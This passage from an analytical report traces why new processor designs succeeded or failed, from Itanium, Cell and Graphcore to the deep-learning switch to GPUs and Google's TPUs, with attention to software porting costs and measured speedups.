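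Branches, where a program can take either of two paths, cause a similar problem. About a quarter of a typical program's instructions are branches, so to fill six slots the compiler has to predict which path the program will follow and take instructions from beyond the branch. A conventional chip also predicts branches, but it can base its predictions on what the program has just done.

Even delays that never vary caused trouble on Itanium. In *Itanium A System Implementor's Tale*, Gray, Chapman and colleagues (2005) optimised a routine that passes messages between programs in a small operating system. The compiled version took 508 cycles. A version they wrote by hand took 170, and the chip was idle for 87 of those. Rearranging the instructions with the help of Intel's manuals cut the total to 95. The manuals contained little about how long each instruction took, so the team measured the delays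 themselves and got the routine down to 36 cycles, about half as many as it took on the fastest conventional chip they had tried.

The fall from 508 to 170 cycles is weak evidence against compilers in general, because the compiler used was the weakest available for Itanium and the handwritten version covered only the most common case. The fall from 170 to 36 is better evidence of how much the order of instructions mattered. All the data was already in the cache, so a compiler with a table of the right delays could in principle have done the same. Almost five years after Itanium's introduction, Gray and colleagues thought existing compilers were far from achieving this. Compilers did much better on scientific programs, whose long, regular loops are largely predictable.

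Itanium was also three years late. HP and Intel had planned to deliver it in 1998, but the first design was far too large, and they launched it in 2001 with smaller caches than intended. Ordinary processors were improving by about 50% a year, or 3.4-fold in three years, so the delay alone could have cancelled a twofold lead, although Itanium also gained from a newer manufacturing process in the meantime. The first model ran old x86 programs very slowly. HP and Intel sold only a few thousand systems with it.

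Forecasters had expected Itanium to take 70% of the market for 64-bit servers in 2002. AnandTech (2005) reported that Dell was dropping the chip and Microsoft was losing interest. In 2007, manufacturers sold about 55,000 Itanium servers and 8.4 million x86 servers. HP, whose customers depended on Itanium, agreed in two deals to pay Intel about $690 million to keep making it until 2017. Intel shipped the last Itanium chips in 2021.

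### Cell

Sony, Toshiba and IBM developed the Cell processor for the PlayStation 3, a games console released in 2006. It had one conventional core and eight simpler ones for arithmetic. *Scientific Computing Kernels on the Cell Processor* (Williams, Shalf and colleagues, 2008) gives its peak speed as 204.8 billion operations a second with 32-bit numbers. The peak for AMD's Opteron, a server chip from 2004, was 8.8 billion.

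Each arithmetic core could read and write only its own local memory of 256 kilobytes, which also had to hold its program. An ordinary processor copies data into its cache automatically, but on Cell the programmer had to program every transfer. To multiply large matrices, a program would split them into square tiles and fetch one pair. It would start fetching the next pair while it multiplied the first, then check that the new tiles had arrived before multiplying them. A tile of 64 by 64 numbers takes 16 kilobytes, so storing two tiles from each of the two input matrices and two from the result takes 96 kilobytes. With tiles of 128 by 128, the same arrangement would take 384 kilobytes and no longer fit.

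Williams and colleagues needed about a month to learn to program the Cell chip and write their first program, which had about 600 lines and multiplied a mostly empty matrix by a list of numbers. They then spent a week writing two programs that update each point of a grid from its neighbours. Each had about 250 lines, plus 200 lines shared between them, while a version for an ordinary processor took 15 lines. A faster grid program took them a day. Much of the effort therefore went into learning to program Cell, which a large organisation has to do only once, though each new program still needed hundreds of lines of code.

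The work could make programs much faster. Cell was 26 times as fast as the Opteron at multiplying matrices of 32-bit numbers. But most scientific programs need 64-bit numbers, which video games rarely use, and Cell processed these at about a fourteenth of the speed. With 64-bit numbers, it was only 3.7 times as fast as the Opteron at matrix multiplication. On other tasks it was about 5 to 35 times as fast, though some of these figures come from a model of the chip rather than a test.

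IBM largely fixed this weakness in a later version, which could do over 100 billion 64-bit operations a second. It combined the new chip with Opteron processors in Roadrunner, a $121 million supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In June 2008 Roadrunner became the first computer to pass a million billion operations a second (a petaflop), according to *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* by TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers.

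Seventeen months later, a German news site quoted an IBM executive as saying the company had stopped work on the next version of Cell for supercomputers, which was to have 32 arithmetic cores. IBM replied that it was still investing in the technology and making Cell for the PlayStation 3 (Burt, 2009, *IBM Says Cell Processor Technology Will Continue*). IBM never released the 32-core chip. Los Alamos shut Roadrunner down in March 2013.

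Bryan (2013), in *End of the line for Roadrunner supercomputer*, attributes the shutdown to the arrival of smaller, faster, cheaper machines that used less energy. Figures in TOP500's *With Roadrunner's Retirement, Petascale Enters Middle Age* contradict the point about energy. Cielo, which took over some of Roadrunner's work, ran at 1.4 petaflops on nearly 4 megawatts, while Roadrunner ran at about one petaflop on a little over 2.3 megawatts, so Cielo did roughly a fifth less work per unit of energy. But Cielo used only x86 chips, which made it much easier to program.

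Cell's lack of a successor made the software problem worse, because few people will spend months writing code for a chip that is being discontinued. Nvidia's GPUs offered a similar gain in arithmetic and had successors. Programmers of both chips moved data by hand into small local memories, which held only 16 kilobytes on the first CUDA chips. Cell's arithmetic cores could not run a program until the programmer had arranged these transfers. A GPU program could also read main memory directly, so a beginner's first version would run, though slowly, and could be improved step by step.

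Cell succeeded in the PlayStation 3, where game developers had no other chip to choose. They learned to use it because Sony sold tens of millions of consoles. Sony switched to an x86 chip from AMD for the PlayStation 4 in 2013.

### The Connection Machine and Xeon Phi

In the mid-1980s, the start-up Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 very simple processors that all carried out the same instruction on different data. Users had to rewrite their programs in special parallel languages. The company went bankrupt in 1994. Hooker attributes this to the end of its early funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and to the lack of a consumer market to support such machines.

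Ordinary chips would have been hard to beat in any case. They improved by 50% a year, fast enough to erase a tenfold lead in under six years. Lisp machines, computers built for the AI language Lisp, had the same problem although their software was excellent. Programmers admired the machines' tools for writing and correcting code, but by the late 1980s ordinary workstations ran Lisp well enough at a lower price.

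Intel tried to avoid the software problem with Xeon Phi, an accelerator it launched in 2012. One model had 60 x86 cores and a peak speed of about a trillion 64-bit operations a second, three times that of a typical server with two Xeon processors. Programmers could keep their languages and tools and recompile their existing code. But to reach full speed, a program had to keep up to 240 threads busy, and each instruction had to work on eight numbers at once. Code that handled one number at a time could reach at most an eighth of the peak.

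Xeon Phi's individual cores were also slow. Suppose a program spends 95% of its time on work that runs three times as fast on Xeon Phi, and the other 5% on single-core work that takes five times as long there. The whole program then runs only 1.8 times as fast. Code was easy to move to Xeon Phi but hard to make fast, so it had portability without performance portability.

Other causes contributed here too. Nvidia released a GPU with a higher peak speed in the same month, and in 2017 Intel gave its ordinary Xeons instructions that, like Xeon Phi's, work on eight numbers at once. Intel planned to make a new generation of Xeon Phi with its 10-nanometre manufacturing process, but the process was years late, and Intel cancelled the chip in 2017. By 2020 Intel had stopped selling the whole line.

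### Graphcore's IPU

Of these companies, only the British start-up Graphcore, founded in 2016, designed its chip for neural networks in their current form. Its second IPU, from 2020, had 1,472 cores and about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory. The cores could read this memory at a combined 47.5 trillion bytes a second, about 30 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 could read its main memory.

Like Itanium, the IPU depended on its compiler to plan ahead. Before a program started, the compiler decided when each core would send data and to which other cores. Planning ahead works better for neural networks than for ordinary programs because a network performs much the same steps on every input. Chips that rely on the compiler like this have also done well in signal processing, where programs are small and predictable. But as with XLA, an input of a new shape generally required recompiling, which could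 take many minutes. Graphcore also had to write its own libraries and connect them to PyTorch, while researchers kept releasing new kernels for CUDA.

A larger problem was that models outgrew the chip's memory, which better software could not have enlarged. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Holding them all in on-chip memory would take about 390 IPUs. Graphcore's machines also had ordinary memory, but it was far slower than the memory on an A100, so the IPU lost its main advantage for the models that buyers increasingly wanted to run.

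Graphcore raised roughly $700 million from investors but had revenue of $2.7 million in 2022. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, bought it in 2024.

### Translating old programs

The US computer maker DEC released its Alpha processor in 1992. In 1996, the fastest Alpha ran at 500 megahertz and Intel's fastest PC processor at 200. Alpha also led on standard performance tests, though by less than the clock speeds suggest. Microsoft had made a version of Windows for Alpha, but most Windows programs were available only for x86 processors such as Intel's.

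DEC's FX!32 automatically translated x86 programs to run on Alpha processors. The first time a user ran a program, FX!32 emulated an x86 processor one instruction at a time and recorded which parts of the program ran. Afterwards it translated those parts into Alpha instructions and saved them, so the program ran faster the next time.

Translation usually makes programs run somewhat slower, so a buyer could pay more for an Alpha computer than for a PC and find that it ran most programs no faster.

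FX!32 worked, but it did not save Alpha, one of the fastest processors of its time. PC makers bought x86 chips in enormous numbers, which kept prices low and paid for rapid improvements. DEC had no comparable market, and Compaq bought the company in 1998. Microsoft and Compaq ended Windows on Alpha the next year. Alpha computers with DEC's own operating systems had plenty of software, but in 2001 Compaq decided to replace the chip with Itanium, which soon failed too. These computers stayed on sale until 2007.

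Apple has used translation more successfully. In November 2020 it began to replace the Intel processors in its Macs with its own chips, which use the Arm instruction set. Apple advertised the first, the M1, as up to 3.5 times as fast as the processor in the previous MacBook Air, though this was a best case and that laptop's Intel chip was slow. Apple's translator, Rosetta 2, converts most of an x86 program before it first runs. In early tests, translated programs typically ran at about 70–80% of native speed, so many of them ran faster on the new Macs than on the old ones.

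Apple had also changed the chip to make translation easier. On an x86 processor, other cores see a program's changes to memory in the order the program made them. Arm processors don't guarantee this, so a translator normally has to add instructions around many memory operations. Apple gave its chips a mode that follows the x86 ordering rule, so Rosetta 2 doesn't need these instructions.

Apple had two further advantages over DEC. It could pay for chip design with iPhone sales, and it could stop selling Intel Macs, which it did in 2023. Software companies therefore knew their customers would move, and had good reason to release Arm versions. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, Apple could set everybody's expectations, while DEC had to hope customers would choose Alpha over a PC.

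### Switches that needed no translation

AMD took a simpler route to 64-bit computing than Intel and HP. The main benefit of 64-bit processors was that a program could use more than four gigabytes of memory directly. AMD added 64-bit instructions to x86 and kept the old ones, so its Opteron of 2003 ran existing programs at full speed. A company could buy Opterons as ordinary servers, then later move to a 64-bit operating system and switch to 64-bit programs one at a time. The porting cost *F* in the switching rule was therefore almost zero at purchase.

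Intel put AMD's instructions into its Xeons in 2004, partly under pressure from Microsoft, and by 2009 most new servers had processors that used them. Itanium's delays had left the market open. AMD's design succeeded even though it only removed a limit that customers were about to reach and was not a radically better way to compute.

Arm processors for servers failed several times before they succeeded. The start-up Calxeda closed in 2013, and Qualcomm gave up its Centriq server chip in 2018, about a year after launching it. Amazon introduced its own Arm processor, Graviton, also in 2018. It advertised that the second version gave up to 40% better price-performance than comparable x86 servers in its cloud, though Amazon sets the rental price of both.

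Much of the software was ready by then. Arm already had good compilers because of smartphones. Many server programs are open source, so anyone can recompile them, and programs in languages such as Python and Java often need no changes. Amazon also moved its own services, such as the databases it runs for customers, to Graviton, and customers could rent a single Graviton server by the hour to test their code. Calxeda and Qualcomm first had to persuade other companies to buy their chips.

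In December 2024, Amazon said that Graviton had made up more than half of the processor capacity it added over the previous two years. The switch had taken about six years. If half of spending goes to a chip with 1.4 times the price-performance, the average rises by 20%. Over six years, that is about 3% a year, so even a successful switch can barely show in the price-performance trend.

### Failures and successes compared

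| Processor | Advantage on paper | Demand on software | Years on sale | Other causes of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itanium | Over 2 times a conventional design, in simulation | Compiler must schedule instructions in advance | 2001–2021 | Three years late, slow on old programs |
| Cell | 23 times an Opteron's 32-bit peak | Programmers move data by hand | From 2006 | Weak 64-bit arithmetic at first, GPUs |
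| Connection Machine | Up to 65,536 processors | New parallel languages | Mid-1980s to 1994 | Lost funding, better ordinary chips |
| Xeon Phi | 3 times a two-processor server | Hundreds of threads, eight numbers at once | 2012–2020 | GPUs, manufacturing delays |
| Graphcore IPU | 30 times the A100's memory bandwidth | New compiler and libraries | 2018–2024, then sold | Models outgrew its memory |
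| Alpha | 2.5 times the clock speed | Translation of Windows programs | 1992–2007 | Small market, high price |
| AMD's 64-bit x86 | More usable memory | None for old programs | Since 2003 | Itanium's delays |
| Apple's M1 | Up to 3.5 times the old laptop chip | Translation, then recompiling | From 2020 | Apple withdrew Intel Macs |
| Graviton | Up to 1.4 times the price-performance | Mostly recompiling | Since 2018 | Amazon sets the prices |

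In the three successful switches, customers could run useful programs from the start and benefit before anyone had optimised the software. Programmers could also work as before, because each new chip was still a conventional processor with automatic caches. Each switch had the support of a company that could sell or use the chips in large numbers. Alpha met the first two conditions reasonably well, so its failure suggests that good translation is not enough without a large market.

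This comparison is less encouraging for unusual AI hardware than for another GPU. All three successes moved from one conventional processor to another, and the chips that required programmers to reorganise their work failed outside protected markets such as games consoles. However, owners of ordinary computers use thousands of different programs, whereas a company that runs one large language model can concentrate on a few important kernels.

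### Why the list exaggerates the role of software

Itanium and Cell often appear in discussions of software problems because people remember them for those problems, while chips that failed for other reasons are forgotten and left out. These cases are therefore not a random sample. Suppose companies launch 50 new processors that are hard to program and 50 that are easy to program, and 45 of each kind fail. Someone who collected only the hard-to-program failures would have 45 striking examples, even though programming difficulty had made no difference to the failure rate. Measuring its effect would require a list of all the processors launched, including those that succeeded despite being hard to program, as GPUs did.

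Explanations of why these chips failed are also unreliable. An engineer whose chip failed may prefer to blame the compilers. Several causes usually occurred together, so it makes little sense to divide the blame exactly. For example, when a chip is late, programmers have less reason to write for it, and poor software then reduces sales, which leaves less money for the next chip.

The cases are better evidence of how software can waste a chip's speed than of how often it decides whether a chip succeeds, because Gray and colleagues measured the wasted speed directly on Itanium. They also provide little evidence about a device with a very large advantage over every alternative. Cell comes closest, because it beat an Opteron more than tenfold on some tasks and still lost its place in supercomputers. But its buyers could choose GPUs instead, and Cell's lead over GPUs was far smaller.

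## Deep learning's move from CPUs to GPUs, 2009 to 2014

GPUs were also hard to program, yet by 2014 nearly all the teams in the leading image-recognition contest used them. This switch from CPUs is the closest precedent for a change of AI hardware today, because neural networks already spent most of their time on matrix arithmetic and several teams measured the gains from switching.

### Early experiments

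The first neural networks on GPUs date from the mid-2000s. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, mentions one by Oh and Jung from 2004, and other researchers followed in 2005 and 2006. At the time, programmers could use a GPU only by presenting their calculation as a drawing task, for instance by storing a matrix as an image. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) recalls that such programs were hard to write and debug, and that the early speedups were relatively modest. CUDA, which Nvidia announced in 2006 and first released in 2007, let programmers write for the company's GPUs in a language much like C.

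In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained networks on a GTX 280, a gaming card. Their first obstacle was the time spent copying data to and from the card. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows each took about 20 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic took only 0.5% and copying took the rest. They therefore kept the network's weights on the card throughout training and sent over the training examples in large batches. Their largest densely connected network, with 45 million weights, then processed a million examples in 29 minutes, compared with 35 hours on a dual-core CPU.

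Cireşan and colleagues, at the Swiss institute IDSIA, used the same model of card to recognise handwritten digits. They used an existing algorithm with bigger networks and more training. Their best network took 114.5 hours to train and would have taken about half a year on a CPU. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits. The previous record was 39, so the improvement was unlikely to persuade anyone who preferred other methods.

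The following year, the same team wrote a GPU program for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports that one pass through a set of images of toy-like 3D objects took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU. The team's result for this set is an average over 100 training runs of five passes each, which would take about 12 days on one GPU and two years on the CPU, so they could hardly have done the experiment without GPUs.

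GPUs were also becoming easier to program. The GTX 480 had an automatic cache for its main memory, which saved Cireşan and colleagues much of the work of arranging data by hand. Their program ran two to three times as fast on it as on the previous generation. Later in 2011, the same group won a contest in recognising traffic signs with GPU-trained networks, which had an error rate of 0.56%, compared with 1.19% for people.

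### How much faster were GPUs?

The best-known papers report larger speedups than some others. *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2011) reports speedups of 2 to 24 times. NVIDIA's *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library* (2014) reports a speedup of more than 10 times for a server GPU training a standard image-recognition network.

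| Source | Year | Task | Speedup over a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | 2009 | Densely connected networks | 13–73 |
| Raina and colleagues | 2009 | Networks whose neurons each see a small patch | 9–10 |
| Raina and colleagues | 2009 | Sparse coding, another learning method | 5–15 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | 2010 | Densely connected networks | 40 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | 2011 | Convolutional networks | 10–60 |
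| *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* | 2011 | Convolutional networks | 2–24 |
| NVIDIA | 2014 | Convolutional network | Over 10 |

These figures depend on the quality of the CPU program. Raina and colleagues used a fast matrix library and both cores of their CPU, and on the largest network the second core made the program 1.8 times as fast. Cireşan and colleagues had a four-core CPU in 2010 but thought training was hard to spread over several cores, so their CPU program probably used only one. A program that used all four well might have cut their GPU speedup from 40 times to little more than 10. Tenfold is a cautious estimate of the GPU speedup for large networks.

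### AlexNet and the ImageNet competition

In the yearly ImageNet challenge, teams trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs to name the object in new ones, with five guesses per photograph. The 2010 and 2011 winners used hand-designed visual features. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

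AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that launched at about $500 each, according to NVIDIA (2015). A single CPU was 10 to 60 times slower than one card, so training on it would have taken between four months and two years, longer than the roughly three months that ImageNet competitors usually had.

Milakov's Nvidia slides, *Deep Learning With GPUs*, put the share of teams in the ImageNet competition that used GPUs at 15%, 83% and 95%, apparently for 2012, 2013 and 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the competition, lists each year's teams.

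| Year | Teams | Winning error rate | Winner's method | Teams using GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features | No figure |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features | At least 1 |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | Convolutional network, GPUs | 15% |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | Convolutional networks, GPUs | 83% |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Convolutional network, CPUs | 95% |

The shares fit the organisers' counts, since 15% is about one team in six and 83% is 20 teams out of 24. Nvidia stood to benefit from high figures, and it provided hardware to teams that needed GPUs in 2013 and 2014. But the organisers also report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, which few teams could have trained in time on CPUs. Google was an exception, and trained its winning 2014 network on CPUs.

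ImageNet teams were not typical of all AI users, and adoption by companies is harder to measure. In 2014, NVIDIA named Adobe, Baidu, Nuance and Yandex among the companies that had publicly acknowledged using GPUs for deep learning.

### 16,000 CPU cores or 12 GPUs

Google's 2012 cat-recognising network had over a billion weights and learned from unlabelled frames of YouTube videos. *Building high level features*, Google's paper on the network, reports that the images measured 200 by 200 pixels, while researchers typically used 32 by 32. Training took a few days on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines.

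Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines, each with four gaming GPUs and eight CPU cores. Hooker's figure of two CPU cores and four GPUs is therefore too low. As in Google's network, some neurons learned to respond to faces. The best one distinguished faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing.

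The prices people quote come from press reports, not from either team's paper. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put Google's equipment at about $1 million and the GPU system at about $20,000, a ratio of 50 to 1. Google's total works out to $1,000 per server, which looks low, so the true ratio may have been higher.

This ratio is still a poor measure of the chips themselves. Each GPU replaced about 1,300 CPU cores, whereas Raina and colleagues had found a GPU to be at most 73 times as fast as two cores. Coates and colleagues used faster GPUs, but much of the remaining difference probably came from the difficulty of coordinating 1,000 machines.

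The GPU system also took considerable work. The first kernel that Coates and colleagues wrote for the main operation ran at 300 billion operations a second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They then changed the neural network so that whole blocks of neurons received the same patch of the image as input, which let the GPU process each block as a dense matrix multiplication. On a GTX 680, the new kernels reached 702 to 885 billion operations a second. The system also needed a fast connection between machines, because copying a gigabyte of weights over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, while the GPU needed milliseconds to process an image.

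They then trained a network with 11 billion weights in about three days on 16 machines. Cheap computing had made a network of this size possible, but nobody yet knew how to make good use of it, and its best face neuron was slightly less accurate than the smaller network's.

### cuDNN came after the switch

Until 2014, the developers of each neural-network framework wrote their own GPU kernels and had to tune them again for new chips. Coates and colleagues suggested that someone could package such kernels as a library. Bryan Catanzaro, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote the paper on cuDNN, Nvidia's library of such kernels.

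Nvidia's cuDNN library made Caffe, a popular framework, 36% faster on a standard model, according to Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014). The library reached 23–35% of peak speed on one GPU and 30–51% on a newer one, and users did not have to change their code. Its speed ranged from 0.8 to 2.25 times that of cuda-convnet2, a set of kernels by a single researcher, Krizhevsky, so his code was still faster in some cases.

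Most ImageNet teams already used GPUs by 2013, before Nvidia released cuDNN, so cuDNN cannot be why they switched. It gave them a reason to stay with Nvidia, because it let them train standard convolutional networks without writing parallel code themselves. The lock-in around Nvidia's neural-network libraries therefore developed largely after the switch to GPUs.

### Five years, then one

AlexNet appeared five years after the release of CUDA and eight years after Oh and Jung's network. The share of ImageNet teams using GPUs reached 83% one year after AlexNet and 95% after two. If the first strong result was instead the digit record of 2010, it came three years after CUDA, and GPU use reached those shares three and four years after the record.

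Software explains only part of the first lag, since Raina and colleagues had a fast program within two years of CUDA's release. For most of the remaining time, the leading methods in image recognition were not neural networks, so most of the field had little use for a better machine to train them. Rob Fergus of New York University calls AlexNet's 2012 result "a big surprise" in the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They're Seeing*. Researchers switched to neural networks because of that result, and they needed GPUs to train them.

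After that, researchers faced few obstacles to using GPUs. Gamers had already paid for the chips' development and mass production. In *Implementing Neural Networks on GPU Hardware*, Gauntt (2010) describes GPUs as cheap and ubiquitous, with performance growing two to three times as fast as that of CPUs. A student could buy one for a few hundred dollars, put it in an existing computer and move only the slow part of a program to it. In 2010, for example, Cireşan's team left much of its image preparation on the CPU.

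The switch took little new code. Dan Cireşan wrote the GPU code for the digit networks, and one colleague helped debug it. Four operations took up most of the running time of Coates and colleagues' program. Few teams had old neural-network code to port. Only 21 teams had entered ImageNet in its first three years, and most of the 24 teams that entered in 2013 were newcomers. In the switching rule, *F* was a few months of one person's time and *a* was ten or more.

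GPUs also gave nearly the same results as CPUs. In 2011, Cireşan and colleagues checked their GPU program by comparing its networks with ones they had trained on a CPU, and treated matching results as a strong sign that the program was correct.

### What a new device would face today

A photonic or analog processor would meet few of these conditions. It has no video-game market to pay for its development, and researchers could not buy one for $500 to try at home. An analog device's output would also differ slightly from a GPU's, so a user could not check a program just by comparing the two outputs.

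Matching the tenfold advantage would be even harder. GPUs were competing with CPUs, which were not designed for multiplying large matrices. A new device has to beat GPUs that have tensor cores and kernels improved over many years. Its users also have far more to port, because PyTorch alone has thousands of operators, whereas the first cuDNN covered little more than convolutions and a few simple functions.

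One condition still partly holds, because a small team could write the few kernels that perform most of the computation in a single transformer. AMD's GPUs meet more of the conditions, since they are already mass-produced and handle numbers the same way as Nvidia's. But Meta found the MI350X about equal to the B200, not ten times better.

### A jump for laboratories, not for hardware

Whether the switch was a discontinuity depends on whose computing per dollar one measures. A laboratory that bought its first GPU saw a sudden improvement. Cireşan and colleagues estimated in 2010 that computing power per euro had grown 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, a tenfold speedup equals three to five years of progress, and the largest speedup, 73-fold, equals six to nine, which is less than a ten-year jump. The cost of the card reduces the gain further. If computing power per euro had grown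 only 35% a year, a 40-fold gain would equal 12 years of progress, but that rate is well below their estimate.

Average computing per dollar across all ImageNet teams changed less abruptly. If GPUs gave ten times as much computing per dollar as CPUs, and the share of teams using GPUs roughly matched their share of spending, the average improved 3.6-fold in the year that share rose from 15% to 83%. On the same trend, that improvement would have taken two to three years.

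The price-performance of the best available hardware did not jump in 2012. The GTX 580 was about two years old by then. GPUs had improved steadily throughout the 2000s, but researchers were late to start using these chips, which gamers already owned.

GPUs were improving faster than CPUs, so their advantage kept growing until researchers had a reason to switch, and the delay made the eventual jump larger. Suppose GPUs were three times better than CPUs for neural networks in 2005, and improved by 60% a year while CPUs improved by 25%. By 2012 GPUs would have been 17 times better. A laboratory that switched in 2005 would have gained threefold at once and the rest gradually, while one that waited until 2012 would have gained 17-fold in a single step. If CPUs had been improving faster, the delay would have reduced the GPUs' advantage.

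## Google's TPUs and other cloud companies' own chips

Google put its own AI chip, the TPU, into its data centres in 2015, three years after AlexNet won ImageNet on GPUs. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta later designed chips too. None of these chips runs CUDA code, but that matters little to a company that owns the models, the compiler and the data centres. Such a company can choose which programs to move to the new chip, write fast kernels only for those, and leave the rest on GPUs. It also doesn't have to convince outside customers that software will appear, which is the problem Katz and Shapiro described.

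### The first TPU

Google had considered special chips since 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run almost free on spare capacity. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google then bought GPUs for training and started a project to build a chip for inference (running trained networks) with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. The team designed, verified, built and installed the TPU in 15 months.

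Google kept the chip simple to save time. It plugged into existing servers as a GPU does, and the server's CPU sent it instructions. It had only about a dozen instructions, and the five main ones read the inputs, read the weights, multiplied them, applied the neurons' activation function and wrote the results back.

The multiplying happens in a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 cells that each hold one weight and pass numbers to their neighbours. Reading a large on-chip memory takes far more energy than arithmetic, so the grid saves energy by reusing each number it reads. In a smaller grid of two by two cells, for example, the top row might hold the weights 1 and 2 and the bottom row 3 and 4, with 5 and 6 as the inputs.

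1. In the first cycle, 5 enters the top-left cell, which calculates 5 × 1 = 5. The cell passes the input to the right and the product down.
2. In the second cycle, the top-right cell calculates 5 × 2 = 10 and passes it down. Meanwhile 6 enters the bottom-left cell, which calculates 6 × 3 = 18, adds the 5 from above and outputs 23.
3. In the third cycle, 6 reaches the bottom-right cell, which calculates 6 × 4 = 24, adds the 10 from above and outputs 34.

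The next pair of inputs follows one cycle behind, so once the grid is full, it finishes a row of results every cycle. In the TPU, each input takes part in 256 multiplications. The chip has 65,536 cells and runs at 700 million cycles a second, so it can perform at most 92 trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately.

Google had to port very little software to the TPU. Six programs made up 95% of the demand for neural-network inference in its data centres, and each was 100 to 1,500 lines long, typically written in Google's framework TensorFlow. The TPU's software accepted the same calls as the GPU version and compiled a network the first time it ran. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the chip's success partly to the fact that developers did not have to rewrite their programs for very different hardware.

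### Fifteen times as fast as a K80

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips in the same data centres, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80, a card with two GPUs. The table gives the TPU's speed relative to one CPU and to one of the K80's GPUs.

| Program | Share of TPU use | Against the CPU | Against the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densely connected network 1 | 61% with the next | 41.0 | 16.7 |
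| Densely connected network 2 | | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| Recurrent network 1 | 29% with the next | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Recurrent network 2 | | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional network 1 | 5% with the next | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional network 2 | | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Average weighted by use | | 29.2 | 15.3 |

Part of the advantage came from limits on response time. One of the programs had to return 99% of its answers within 7 milliseconds. The GPU could meet this limit only with small batches, which held it to 37% of its top speed, while the TPU still ran at 80% of its top speed.

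Whole TPU servers did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the K80 GPU servers and 17 to 34 times as much as the CPU servers. The better-known figures, 25 to 29 times the GPU and 41 to 83 times the CPU, exclude the power used by the host CPU. Google withheld prices, so outsiders can't tell whether it reached its tenfold target for cost.

The older chips were also a weak baseline. The CPU ran the programs in floating point, while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Google had converted one program to 8 bits for the CPU, which made it run about 3.5 times as fast. A similar gain on the other programs would reduce the range from 41–83 to 12–24. The K80 used a GPU design from 2012, and Google ran it with its speed boost switched off. Jouppi and colleagues tested the boost on one program and found that it raised performance per watt by only about 10%.

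Nvidia soon closed much of the gap. Its P40, released in 2016, had a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's, whereas the K80's GPU had a peak of 2.8 trillion operations a second of any kind. The P40 also had about ten times the TPU's memory bandwidth, and memory bandwidth limited the speed of four of the six programs on the TPU. Jouppi and colleagues reply that nobody knew how much of its peak the P40 could reach within the response-time limits, and that using the K80's type of memory would alone have made the TPU two to three times as fast. Even so, the TPU's fifteenfold lead was over a general-purpose GPU from before Nvidia designed its chips for neural networks.

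### Eleven years to native PyTorch

Outsiders could not use the first TPU. Google designed the second version, announced in 2017, for training as well as inference, and began renting it to cloud customers in 2018. Customers could program it in TensorFlow through the XLA compiler. Google released a second framework, JAX, at the end of 2018, but by then many researchers preferred PyTorch.

PyTorch users could run programs on TPUs through a separate library, PyTorch/XLA, which Google declared ready for general use in 2020. According to PyTorch, the library also supports other hardware, including GPUs and Amazon's AI chips. PyTorch/XLA normally collects operations and compiles them together instead of running each one when the program reaches it, so a small change to a program can set off a long recompilation. Mince and colleagues used PyTorch/XLA when they found that 44% of the PyTorch functions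 they tested failed on a TPU in some way.

Google started again in mid-2025 with TorchTPU, according to *TorchTPU를 소개합니다* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a Korean translation of the launch announcement. The engineers presented the project in April 2026, and *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes models that run on clusters of around 100,000 chips. Google develops TorchTPU openly with Meta, where PyTorch originated (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*). TorchTPU can run operations one at a time or pass a whole model to PyTorch's own compiler. Google published the code on 20 October 2026.

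Custom kernels still have to be written specifically for the TPU. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026) notes that TorchTPU can call kernels written in Pallas, JAX's kernel language, so people who already have TPU kernels can keep using them. People moving from Nvidia have no TPU kernels to reuse. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) reports that Google acknowledges some models may need custom kernels or design changes to get the most from the chips.

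The lack of native support also made more work for the developers of serving programs. In July 2026, the serving engine SGLang ran on TPUs only through a separate JAX version, with a PyTorch version planned for later in the year, according to LMSYS. Native support lets the developers of such engines reuse much of the code they already maintain for GPUs.

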